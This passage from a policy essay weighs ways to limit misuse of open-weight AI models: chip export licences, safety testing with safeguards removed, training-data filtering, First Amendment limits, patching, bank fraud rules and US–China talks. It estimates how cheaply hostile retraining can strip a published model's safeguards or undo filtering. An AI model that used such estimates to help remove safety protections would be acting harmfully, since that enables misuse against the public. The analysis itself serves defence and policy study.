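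The government could also try to control access to a model that stays on its developer's servers, as it did with Fable 5 in June. Harvard Law Review doubts that this was lawful, because a user who sends a prompt never sees the weights or the source code, and the agency had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government might reply that users can copy a model through distillation. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough work, and the rules still don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

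Chips are the strongest chokepoint. China's developers could rent American chips in other countries, and a rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units, where a chip's units are its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers counts as 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 such chips.

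Training a model with 10^26 operations on 750 chips would take more than four years. Removing a published model's safeguards, which takes perhaps 10^20 operations, would take about two minutes on the same chips. The rule could therefore delay the next Chinese frontier model, but it does not stop people from modifying one that is already published.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there were passing chips on to get around controls. Moving thousands of chips is still much harder than moving a mailing list. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, expects export controls to gain time at best, since open-weight releases spread the know-how.

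Controls on open-weight models themselves would have greater drawbacks and achieve less. According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy site, developers would have to verify who was downloading the models, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

### What developers could do before publishing

MacCarthy, who opposes exempting open-weight models from the federal tests, also opposes banning Chinese models. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for every model, wherever it comes from. A useful test of an open-weight model starts with its safeguards removed. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing its open-weight gpt-oss models, retraining the larger one to be as capable as its researchers could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model,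 and only slightly better at biology than open-weight models already available.

The method was sound, but the comparison with existing open-weight models gets easier to pass with each release. If each new model is only slightly more capable than those already public, capabilities can rise a long way without any release failing the test. Regulators could avoid this by setting a fixed limit on capabilities.

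A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested how well this protection withstands hostile retraining. Earlier methods, which taught a finished model to refuse or to forget, rarely survived more than a few dozen steps. O'Brien's team instead filtered out texts related to biological threats and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

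That is more than ten times better than the earlier methods, but it is cheap to attack. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the hostile retraining needed about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. One fast chip running at full speed could do that in three and a half hours, for about $7 at $2 an hour. Collecting the text is harder, since 300 million tokens is about 2,000 long books. This might stop an impatient amateur, but a well-funded group could retrain for much longer than the researchers did.

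The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that a search tool found. Filtering suits biology better than hacking. A developer can remove many virology papers from the training data without making a model worse at accounting, but the skills for finding a software flaw overlap heavily with those for writing good code. Coding is also what customers pay for most.

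### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a law against publishing model weights could violate the First Amendment, and lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly work as instructions for a machine. An essay in Lawfare, a site on national security law, argues instead that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech", so laws restricting them would have to pass the strictest constitutional test.

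*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) says that model weights are probably not speech, but warns that restricting their open release would be a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication. American courts seldom allow prior restraints, so they could still strike down a licensing law. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that licensing the publication of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, though it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules.

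*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system, whichever side is right. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court and prove their case if they wanted to block a film. A similar AI law might give officials 30 days to test a model, after which the developer could publish it unless a judge agreed to stop it. This would preserve most of the value of a warning period, but officials would need strong evidence to block a release.

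Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that a company's choices of training data and guardrails are editorial decisions, like a newspaper's choice of articles. If courts agree, a law telling developers which texts to filter out of training data would also be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot's opinions are hard to treat as messages from any human, since everyone at OpenAI might reject them. A duty to test and report the results seems more likely to survive in court than a ban or a filtering rule, because the developer can still publish what it likes.

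None of this prevents a private host from refusing a model, as email providers could refuse any mail. It also doesn't bind the European Union or the Chinese government.

### Repairing what criminals attack

Filters worked on spam no matter who sent it or from where. The closest equivalent for hacking is fixing software flaws before criminals find them, and AI has made this much cheaper. At the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. Each task cost about $152 on average, and models have improved a great deal since.

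Google can change a filter once and protect every Gmail user, whereas a software fix helps only the people who install it. In March 2017, Microsoft issued a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry attack later exploited. Two months later, the attack still spread to more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Money for finding more flaws would have done little for those hospitals, which needed help installing a fix that already existed.

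Banks are in a better position than software makers to limit fraud. A bank can delay a large payment to a new recipient whether a person or a cloned voice talked the customer into it. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of such scams, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives receiving banks a reason to close fraudsters' accounts.

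### What Washington and Beijing have said

Only Beijing, or governments acting together, could limit publication by the Chinese companies that lead in open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into President Xi Jinping's call in July to "encourage open source and openness". Xi also called for "security and controllability" in the same speech, and Webster concludes that China hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

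The United States and China have held talks on AI, but neither has accepted a binding limit on publishing weights. After Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this.

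An agreement between the United States and China to delay the release of some models might be easier to check than most arms control, because publishing a model is public, while secret training would be hard to detect. Both governments could promise to hold back for six months any model that scores above a set level on an agreed hacking test. Anyone could then download a new release and test whether it should have been held back, and each government could enforce the promise at home. China would give up more, however, because its companies have won foreign users through open release.

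### Models that need no intermediary

The main limit on all these measures is that criminals can run a small enough model on their own computers. Once they have downloaded it, there is no hosting account to close and no payment for a bank to refuse. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models already fit on a personal device. The Oxford researchers reported that making an add-on to imitate a real person could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

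These models are weaker than the ones that need a data centre. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models a single gaming card could run matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. Hosts could therefore add some delay for people who can't afford their own server. In the earlier invented example, defenders fix 10% of weak systems a month. If strict hosts pushed ordinary criminals from models five months behind the frontier to home models nine months behind, total harm from a new ability would fall by about a third, from 590 units to 387. A gang that could spend tens of thousands of dollars on hardware would escape the delay.

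Most criminals who run a model at home still depend on intermediaries. A fraudster has to reach victims and collect their money, and a hacker has to get into somebody else's system. Someone who makes sexual images of children and keeps them needs no intermediary, and the Internet Watch Foundation found that offenders could do this entirely offline. Police may learn of such a person only from a seized computer, a tip, or an attempt to share the images.
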